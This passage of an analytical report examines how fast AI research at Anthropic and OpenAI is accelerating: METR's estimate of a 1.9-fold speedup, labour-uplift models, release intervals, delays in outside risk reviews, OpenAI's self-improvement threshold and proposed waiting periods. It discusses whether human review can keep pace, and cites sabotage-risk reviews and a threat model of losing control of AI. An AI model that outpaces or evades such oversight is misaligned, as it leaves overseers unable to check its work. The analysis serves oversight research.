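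The score was also uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview closely. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty. It also did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days later, did not. Anthropic placed that model 1.0 point above the old trend line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. The old line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, because Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a larger class than Opus. Still, one model above the old line is not enough evidence to tell a faster trend from a one-off jump.

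### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn there were more models to plot, including some that Anthropic had not released. METR, an outside group, examined the data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used for training), headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

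Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw staff surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main estimate comes from Bot Mutiny, which reports that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR analysed the data in different ways, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

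The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, which reduces the extra progress per year from about eleven months to about five. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading and 1.9 is the better estimate.

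The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Including the unreleased models rules out that simple explanation and raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

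In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found that a mixed explanation also matched the published points quite well: a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before. This user also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and took them to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, these two add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

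METR could compare the AECI with another indicator. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet twofold, the level it treats as a warning threshold. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. This is close to 1.9, but outsiders cannot tell how independent the two figures are.

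Outsiders can refit the AECI points, as dprkay did, but they can't examine the evidence METR mainly relied on in its assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, which is similar to one of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.

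The estimate could still be right despite the redactions, since METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and disclosed that the redactions removed evidence it considered important. But the public evidence for a doubling is mainly one index at one company, with increasingly saturated benchmarks and a low-end estimate close to no speedup. Without METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, a fair reading of the published numbers would be that progress is somewhere between slightly faster and three times as fast.

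### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Even a perfectly measured slope ratio would not show what caused an acceleration. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 had a ratio of 1.85, almost the same as METR's 1.9, but AI can have had little to do with it, because GPT-4 Turbo, released that month, had a 50% time horizon of under seven minutes. Around then, human researchers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

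Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 and tested which of eight kinds of curve best predicted later results. On three of four measures of capability, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the results about as well, so there may have been no sharp break. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools.

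METR's 1.9-fold speedup is measured against a baseline that begins in March 2024, about when Epoch's faster trend began. It is therefore a speedup over a period that was already fast, and does not simply count the rise of reasoning models again. A claim that AI progress has doubled means little without its baseline. Measured against 2022 and 2023, METR's figure would be higher, perhaps 3.5 if one could multiply ratios from two different indexes.

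In April, Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

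Anthropic also argued, less convincingly, that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the jump could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, rightly calls this backward. If weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, stronger models should be expected to cause a larger one.

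By November, METR had reached a different view of the current pace. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. Better human ideas remain a possible explanation, and METR's reasons for favouring AI are redacted. The researchers also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

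A speedup of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the old rate. If AI causes 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.72, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, AI would contribute only about 0.3. Both contributions are estimates, because nobody has observed Anthropic working without AI in 2026.

### From faster progress to more work

Reviewers need to know how much more work there is, and Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of progress implies far more than a doubling of work. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

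Her argument begins with two sources of progress. A company can train a model with more computing power, or it can find better algorithms, which Anthropic sometimes calls compute multipliers because they have the same effect as extra computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Let *w* be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms and *A* the speedup in algorithms. Then

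progress speedup = *wA* + (1 − *w*).

Doubling the total requires *A* = 2.5 if two thirds of progress came from algorithms, and *A* = 3 if half did. Cotra puts the required value at about 2.5 to 3 but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

Better algorithms in turn depend on two inputs, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use computing power. Economists often describe such a combination with a Cobb–Douglas function:

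*A* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α),

where *L* is the labour uplift, *C* is any increase in computing power for experiments beyond its usual growth, and α is the weight of labour. Cotra treats the two inputs as about equally important, so α is one half. If AI adds nothing to the computing power, *C* is 1 and *A* is the square root of *L*. The labour uplift therefore has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, between 4 and 9.

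She then raises the estimate, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. For example, a lab might find ten compute multipliers a year, each taking 5% more staff time than the last. The staff time per discovery then rises by 63% a year, and the lab keeps up by growing its staff at the same rate. If AI lets the lab find 25 a year instead, the staff time per discovery rises 3.4-fold. Hiring still offsets only a 63% rise, so the uplift from AI has to double within the year to maintain the new pace. An uplift of 6.25 at the start would have to reach about 9 after six months.

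Cotra uses this kind of reasoning to move from 4–9 to a current uplift of perhaps 10, an estimate she calls very uncertain. It is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report, though such surveys have problems of their own.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration and distinguishes it from parallel acceleration, which is equivalent to hiring more people. Ten times the staff would be worth much less, because new people have to coordinate and can't all work on the next step of the same problem. An AI that does 90% of the work doesn't necessarily give a tenfold uplift either, because much of that work may be of low value.

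One can also estimate the uplift from the amount of work produced. Anthropic reported that staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before. This lower bound is compatible with Cotra's figure but does little to confirm it.

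### Five times or forty

Estimates of the labour uplift needed to double the rate of AI progress vary widely. In April, Greenblatt estimated that it would take an uplift of about 5.3. He says the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about 8. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they reported an average uplift of about 4. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that, or 40.

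The disagreement is probably mainly about α, the weight of labour in research. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, as Greenblatt assumes, then *A* must be 2.5 and the required uplift is 2.5^(1/α).

| Weight of labour (α) | Labour uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's choice) | 5.3 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's choice) | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 39 |

Greenblatt considers any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Anthropic has not published its weight, but 0.25 would reproduce its result. With that weight, the company would be assuming that research depends much more on experiments than on the people and AI systems that design them. An uplift of 4 speeds up progress 1.75 times with Greenblatt's weights, but less than 1.3 times with a weight of 0.25.

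The form of the equation matters as well. Under Cobb–Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. A more general function, which economists call CES (constant elasticity of substitution), lets a shortage act as a bottleneck:

*A* = (α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes Cobb–Douglas. With ρ = −1, equal weights and no extra computing power, it becomes Amdahl's law with half the work still done at its old pace. *A* then stays below 2, so no amount of labour would double overall progress. With ρ = −0.5, the required uplift is about 14. A moderate bottleneck could therefore explain Anthropic's figure of 40 without a low weight for labour. Greenblatt thinks Cobb–Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than thirtyfold.

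Anthropic and Greenblatt may also mean different things by uplift. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic's staff were really working as if time ran four times as fast, and guessed about 1.55 times. If quick survey answers overstate the uplift, a survey average of 40 might correspond to a much smaller real one. Anthropic would then be right about its survey without contradicting Greenblatt's estimate. The company could clear this up by publishing the model it used.

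METR's result makes low estimates of the current uplift harder to defend. With Greenblatt's constants, a progress speedup of 1.9 implies a labour uplift of about 4.7 if AI caused all of it and about 3.8 if AI caused 80%. The all-developer figure of 1.4 implies an uplift of only about 2.4. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, who had studied the question closely, expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's assessment. If labour has a weight of only 0.25, a speedup of 1.9 would require an uplift of about 30. Anthropic's staff seem unlikely to be working at anything like that rate, which is evidence against the lowest weights, METR's central estimate or its view that AI is the main cause.

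### The load on reviewers

If the amount of work to review grows in proportion to the labour uplift, *L*, while the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, each piece of work gets 1/*L* of the attention it used to get. At an uplift of 10, a change that used to get 12 minutes of review gets 1.2 minutes. If AI also makes reviewers *v* times as fast, each piece gets the equivalent of *v*/*L* of its former attention, so review has to speed up as much as the rest of the work to keep that attention from falling.

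| Labour uplift | Time per change | Equivalent time if AI doubles reviewing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 2 min 16 s | 4 min 32 s |
| 10 | 1 min 12 s | 2 min 24 s |
| 40 | 18 s | 36 s |

Each of these uplifts is an estimate of what it takes to double progress, or to keep it doubled. Depending on which estimate is right, the same rise in a capabilities index could leave reviewers with two minutes per change or with 18 seconds. The progress speedup is therefore a poor guide to how much time reviewers have, even when it is measured well. Of the three estimates, Anthropic's high conversion figure is the most worrying for review once progress doubles, although it also suggests that the doubling is further off.

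The proportional rule is rough. Some of the uplift comes from faster reading or fewer failed experiments, which add nothing to review. Better models may also need less checking, but agents can produce many dead ends that someone still has to look at. AI assistance counts as extra attention only if it helps reviewers find errors rather than just approve changes faster.

A large serial uplift is also direct evidence about review, because it covers everything that staff do. Under Amdahl's law, a team that spent a tenth of its time on review can't exceed an uplift of 10 if it still reviews everything at the same pace. A company with an uplift of 40 must have made review much faster, cut it back, or spent less than a fortieth of its time on review to begin with. Records of the hours its staff spent on review before and after the uplift would show which.

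Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. If reviewers still checked everything at the old pace, review would probably be such a bottleneck. The finding may mean that AI has made review faster, or that the company is accepting work with less review. Outsiders can't tell because the details of the bottlenecks are redacted.

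## Time between model generations and time needed to review one

Reviewers have to assess a new model before the company comes to rely on it, so the time until the next model arrives limits how long they can take. Calculating this interval, the generation cycle time, requires only two dates and no benchmarks, but the result depends heavily on which dates one picks and what counts as a generation.

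### Three dates for every model

An invented company trains two models on this schedule:

| | Training starts | First internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 January | 1 May | 1 July |
| Model B | 1 April | 1 July | 1 November |
| Cycle time | 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |

Outsiders see only the last column. If the company's earlier releases were three months apart, outsiders would conclude that it is slowing down, although its staff received model B only two months after model A.

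For the review of AI research, the date that matters most is when a model is first used internally, because from then on it can write code and run experiments for its successor. The public version may never do this work. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gives degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

Companies rarely publish the date they first use a model internally, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest public model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The disclosure was in a risk report on the models Anthropic had as of 15 July. Anthropic released its next top models on 1 September, so if the unreleased model has come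 out at all, at least 48 days probably passed between its completion and its release.

Even the release date can be ambiguous. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to a small group of users. It opened a model of that class to everyone on 9 June, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July. The interval since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is 61, 124 or 146 days, depending on whether the April, June or July date is used.

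### Release intervals since 2024

The table lists the models that were Anthropic's most capable when it announced them. It leaves out cheaper models released alongside them, such as the Haiku series. The dates from September 2025 on come mainly from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

| Anthropic model | Announced | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 |
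| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 124 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
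| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 at the latest | at most 90 |

The time between model generations fell from about four months in 2024 to about two months in autumn 2025. It has not fallen since, and the average from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.1 is 67 days.

Many of these steps are updates. If only a new whole number counts as a generation, Anthropic took 444 days to go from Claude 3 to Claude 4 and 383 days to go from Claude 4 to Claude 5. If every launch counts, including those of small models, the average gap between Anthropic's launches from February to October 2026 was 22 days. Version numbers do not show which count is right, because companies choose them partly for marketing. Mythos Preview had no version number but was a much larger step than Opus 4.7.

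OpenAI's model names are harder to put in order because its reasoning models, o1 and o3, were numbered separately. The following table includes only new generations.

| OpenAI model | First public access | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | – |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 at the latest | at most 450 |

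The time between OpenAI's model generations shows no sign of shortening, but OpenAI released many updates between GPT-5 and GPT-6, numbered as high as 5.6. Some of these may have been bigger steps than the one from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Without a common measure of how big each step was, OpenAI's release dates are weak evidence of its pace.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while the interval between releases stayed flat. At the old rate of about 15.5 points a year, scores rose by just under 3 points in a 67-day interval, and at the new rate they rise by more than 5. Reviewers therefore have as long as they had a year ago to study a model that differs almost twice as much from the previous one.

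Mythos Preview made the largest jump in the series, though it arrived after 61 days, slightly sooner than average. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's chart and puts the gain at roughly 8 points. Release dates alone would not have revealed a jump of this size.

Release dates also depend on commercial and safety decisions unrelated to the pace of research. Eadicicco (2026) reports for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause lengthens the interval between public releases even if staff keep receiving stronger models as often as before. It may be a good decision, but it makes the public indicator look reassuring when outsiders know least about the models the company is using.

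### How long outside reviews take

Anthropic writes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. The delays below are the differences between published dates. Neither METR nor Anthropic reports them as a measure of review time.

| Report under review | Starting date | METR's review | Delay in days | Newer top model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, summer 2025 | 5 August 2025 (release of Opus 4.1) | 28 October 2025 | 84 | Sonnet 4.5 |
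| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 (release) | 12 March 2026 | 35 | none |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 5 February 2026 (release of Opus 4.6) | 8 May 2026 | 92 | Mythos Preview |
| Automated research, August 2026 | 15 July 2026 (cut-off for models covered) | 5 November 2026 | 113 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

Three of the four delays are longer than the average interval between Anthropic's top models, and each time Anthropic released a newer top model before the review appeared. The latest of these reviews, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this 113 days after the cut-off date. In the meantime, Anthropic launched Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and all three models of its 5.5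 family.

METR's reading time is only part of each delay. Anthropic published the August report 30 days after the cut-off, and the review followed 83 days later. For the May review, METR worked from the 27 April version of the risk report, only 11 days before publication. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also excludes Mythos Preview from its conclusions, so readers in May could not apply them to the strongest model Anthropic had announced.

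METR's autumn work at Anthropic is the best available guide to the effort a review takes. Going by Bot Mutiny's figures, METR spent about 28 person-weeks there to produce both the review and the separate assessment of the company's speedup. More reviewers could shorten the delay, but interviews and access to internal data also depend on Anthropic's staff.

Some of the delay is useful. In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR noted that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Reviewers who have to finish before a model's first internal use cannot have that evidence. They would need better tests to be as confident, or would have to accept being less confident.

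Outside testing can be quicker when the task is narrower. METR's *June 2026 progress report* records that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A time-horizon evaluation, which measures what a model can do, takes at least one to two weeks. A risk review takes months, and reviewers also have to judge the company's safeguards and arguments. Even a test before release can come too late for AI research if the company's staff are already using the model.

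The frequency of reviews matters as much as their duration, because even one-day reviews would leave gaps if they happened less often than new models came out. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, which is longer than the usual interval between its top models. As of 4 November, METR's latest published review of Anthropic's case on automated research covered Opus 4.6, which was nine months old and three generations behind Anthropic's newest top model.

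These reviews examine a company's case that its models are safe and do not involve reading the code that the models wrote. Anthropic's own staff may understand a model long before METR publishes anything, so the delays are evidence about independent checks rather than internal ones. Independent checks matter most when a company has a commercial reason to be satisfied with its own checks.

### OpenAI's threshold

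Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement that a model can reach in either of two ways. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is that it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so sustainably for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. If a model under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

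A four-week review would take up a fifth of a 20-week interval between model generations, but the interval between o1 and o3 depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025.

| Events counted | Days from o1 to o3 | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Full o1 to announcement of o3 | 15 | 3 |
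| Preview of o1 to announcement of o3 | 99 | 20 |
| Full o1 to release of o3 | 132 | 26 |
| Preview of o1 to release of o3 | 216 | 43 |

OpenAI's figure of four weeks fits best with the time between the two full releases. OpenAI has internal dates, which would be a better basis for a policy on self-improvement, but outsiders could not check a threshold based on them. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or "several months", and gives no way to tell when two steps are equivalent. It proposes instead halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That rule would be clearer, but in May METR considered its own estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so it would first need a set of much longer tasks.

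A company would also be late to confirm that it had crossed the threshold. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress by 2024 standards before it could confirm the speedup. It would also have to show that a model caused the speedup, and even with access to internal data, METR could only guess how much of Anthropic's speedup came from AI.

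The level itself is the larger problem for human review. A fivefold progress speedup is far above METR's estimate of about twofold at Anthropic. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, the weights for labour that Greenblatt and Cotra use imply a labour uplift of about 34 to 49. If review work grew in proportion, the time available for a 12-minute review would shrink to between 15 and 21 seconds. These conversions are very uncertain, but research could outpace review long before OpenAI's lagging indicator moved.

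### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a speed limit among five principles for legislation. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

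Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day restriction on research aimed at making future models more capable, starting when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic may lengthen this period over time. Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and will postpone it further if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

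A wait slows development by less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. Let *D* be the wait in days and *r* the pace of research with the old model as a fraction of the pace with the new one. As long as the next generation is not finished before the wait ends, the delay per generation is

*D*(1 − *r*).

If the old model allows 80% of the new one's pace (*r* = 0.8), a 60-day wait delays progress by 12 days per generation and a 14-day wait by less than three. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, in effect sets *r* to zero by assuming that all progress stops during the wait. He also assumes that six generations remain before Anthropic loses control of its AI, so 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He considers even this generous estimate hopelessly inadequate.

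Forecasters have tested the proposal in a fuller model, in which faster research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The postponed training run would gain only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Both analyses use a model from the AI Futures Project, so their broad agreement is weak confirmation.

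The proposal looks better as a way to give reviewers time. A 60-day wait that delays the next generation by only 12 days gives them 60 days to study a model before it contributes to its successor. Of METR's four reviews, the 35-day one would have fitted into a 60-day wait, and the 84-day one into a 90-day wait. None would have fitted into a 14-day wait, which is just about long enough for a time-horizon evaluation. In practice the fit would be worse, because the wait starts when training ends, while three of the four delays are measured from a later public release. The proposal's wording also doesn't require the company to finish a review, or to act on one, before the wait ends.

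Reviewers would also still have to check the old model's output. If that model keeps producing changes faster than people can read them, the backlog grows throughout the wait.

The effect of a required wait depends on what "significantly greater" means, because a company can improve a model in many small steps. Lifland's projection applies the wait to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If the rule instead covered only models at least 5 index points better than their predecessor, a company could produce a new version every month, each 3 points better than the last, and gain 36 points in a year without ever having to wait. Comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait would make every second version wait. To enforce either rule, someone outside the company would need to know when training ended and when staff first used the model for research. Amodei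 wants evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, and they could check both dates.

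## Staff surveys and trials of productivity

Release dates show how often new models arrive, but not how much more work people get done with them. Staff at the AI companies are well placed to judge this, and Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times.

### Polls at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The wording of the question here follows the paraphrase in Anthropic's June report, which refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card for the method.

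Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, but does not say by how much. It suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about biases or the definition, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains. It still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. METR (2026) describes the survey as a Slack poll. When the figure of 4 first appeared, Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the question or how long people had spent answering it.

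Earlier surveys gave lower figures. In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, 132 of its engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and getting about 50% more done. They chose from bands such as 20–40% more done in the same time. In February 2026, fewer than 20 people answered a survey about Opus 4.6, and their median answer was 2. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that going from 2 to 4 so quickly amounts to 16-fold growth a year, but doubts the absolute numbers. The growth rate is doubtful too, because a different and much larger group answered the later survey.

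Cotra cites a later, informal figure of about 12. Unless Anthropic publishes the question and the sample behind it, outsiders cannot tell whether staff tripled their estimates after March or answered a different question.

The closest comparable figures from OpenAI come from usage records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. It also says that many staff have the impression that agents meaningfully accelerate research, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Running time doesn't measure this acceleration, because an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as many hours as one that spends a day solving a problem.

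### One week of work, several multiples

A reported productivity multiple depends on what the respondent counts. METR distinguishes speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful the results are to the person, their team or their leadership). The two differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project.

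Suppose a researcher who uses AI works a 40-hour week. She spends 20 hours on meetings, reading and planning, which AI does not speed up. She spends 16 hours on code for her planned experiments, which would have taken 32 hours by hand. In the last four hours, she has an agent build a dashboard that would have taken her 120 hours by hand but is worth no more to the project than four hours of her ordinary work. The experiment code and the dashboard code are each 1,300 lines long.

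Without AI, the planned work alone would take her 52 hours. In a 40-hour week she would finish about three quarters of it and write 1,000 lines.

| What the survey asks about | With AI | Without AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for everything she did this week | 40 hours | 172 hours | 4.3 |
| Lines of code written in a week | 2,600 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| Time for the planned work only | 36 hours | 52 hours | 1.4 |
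| Value of a week, in hours of ordinary work | 56 | 40 | 1.4 |

A survey could also ask about Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration. In this example it is again 1.4, because without AI she would have to do 56 hours of ordinary work in 40 hours.

All of these answers are correct. Anthropic's wording suggests a measure based on the planned work, which gives 1.4. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff may instead be counting everything they do with AI, which gives 4.3.

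METR's survey shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. From February to April 2026 it asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about speed and value. The median was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. For value, METR asked in three ways how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR designed the months and fraction questions to give equivalent answers, but they did not.

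These figures may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier overestimates. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. METR found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

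METR prefers to ask about value because it is closer to what an employee contributes to AI progress. Reviewers, however, have to deal with everything staff produce. The hypothetical researcher's dashboard adds little to the project, but someone still has to read its 1,300 lines or decide to skip them. The value of her work rises by a factor of 1.4, and her code output by a factor of 2.6. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research article says of serial acceleration that people who worked faster without AI would still write less code than people working at normal speed with AI, because writing code by hand takes so much effort. An accurate estimate of labour uplift could therefore understate how much the reviewers' workload has grown.

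### The 2025 trial

The clearest evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up comes from a randomised trial of tools that are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Its 16 participants had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

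Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers logged their own time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens. Because they had defined each task before the coin flip, they could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

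Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The developers had forecast 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed it had been 80, even though the measured increase came from their own time logs. Experts in economics predicted 61 minutes, and experts in machine learning predicted 62.

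The developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the trial measured 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by that factor would give 2.7, but there is little reason to expect the same error in 2026, because the models are far better, the people and projects are different, and Anthropic asked about output rather than time. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from their setting, in which developers knew large, mature projects very well and had to meet high standards. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten.

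### Developers who will not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on task time.

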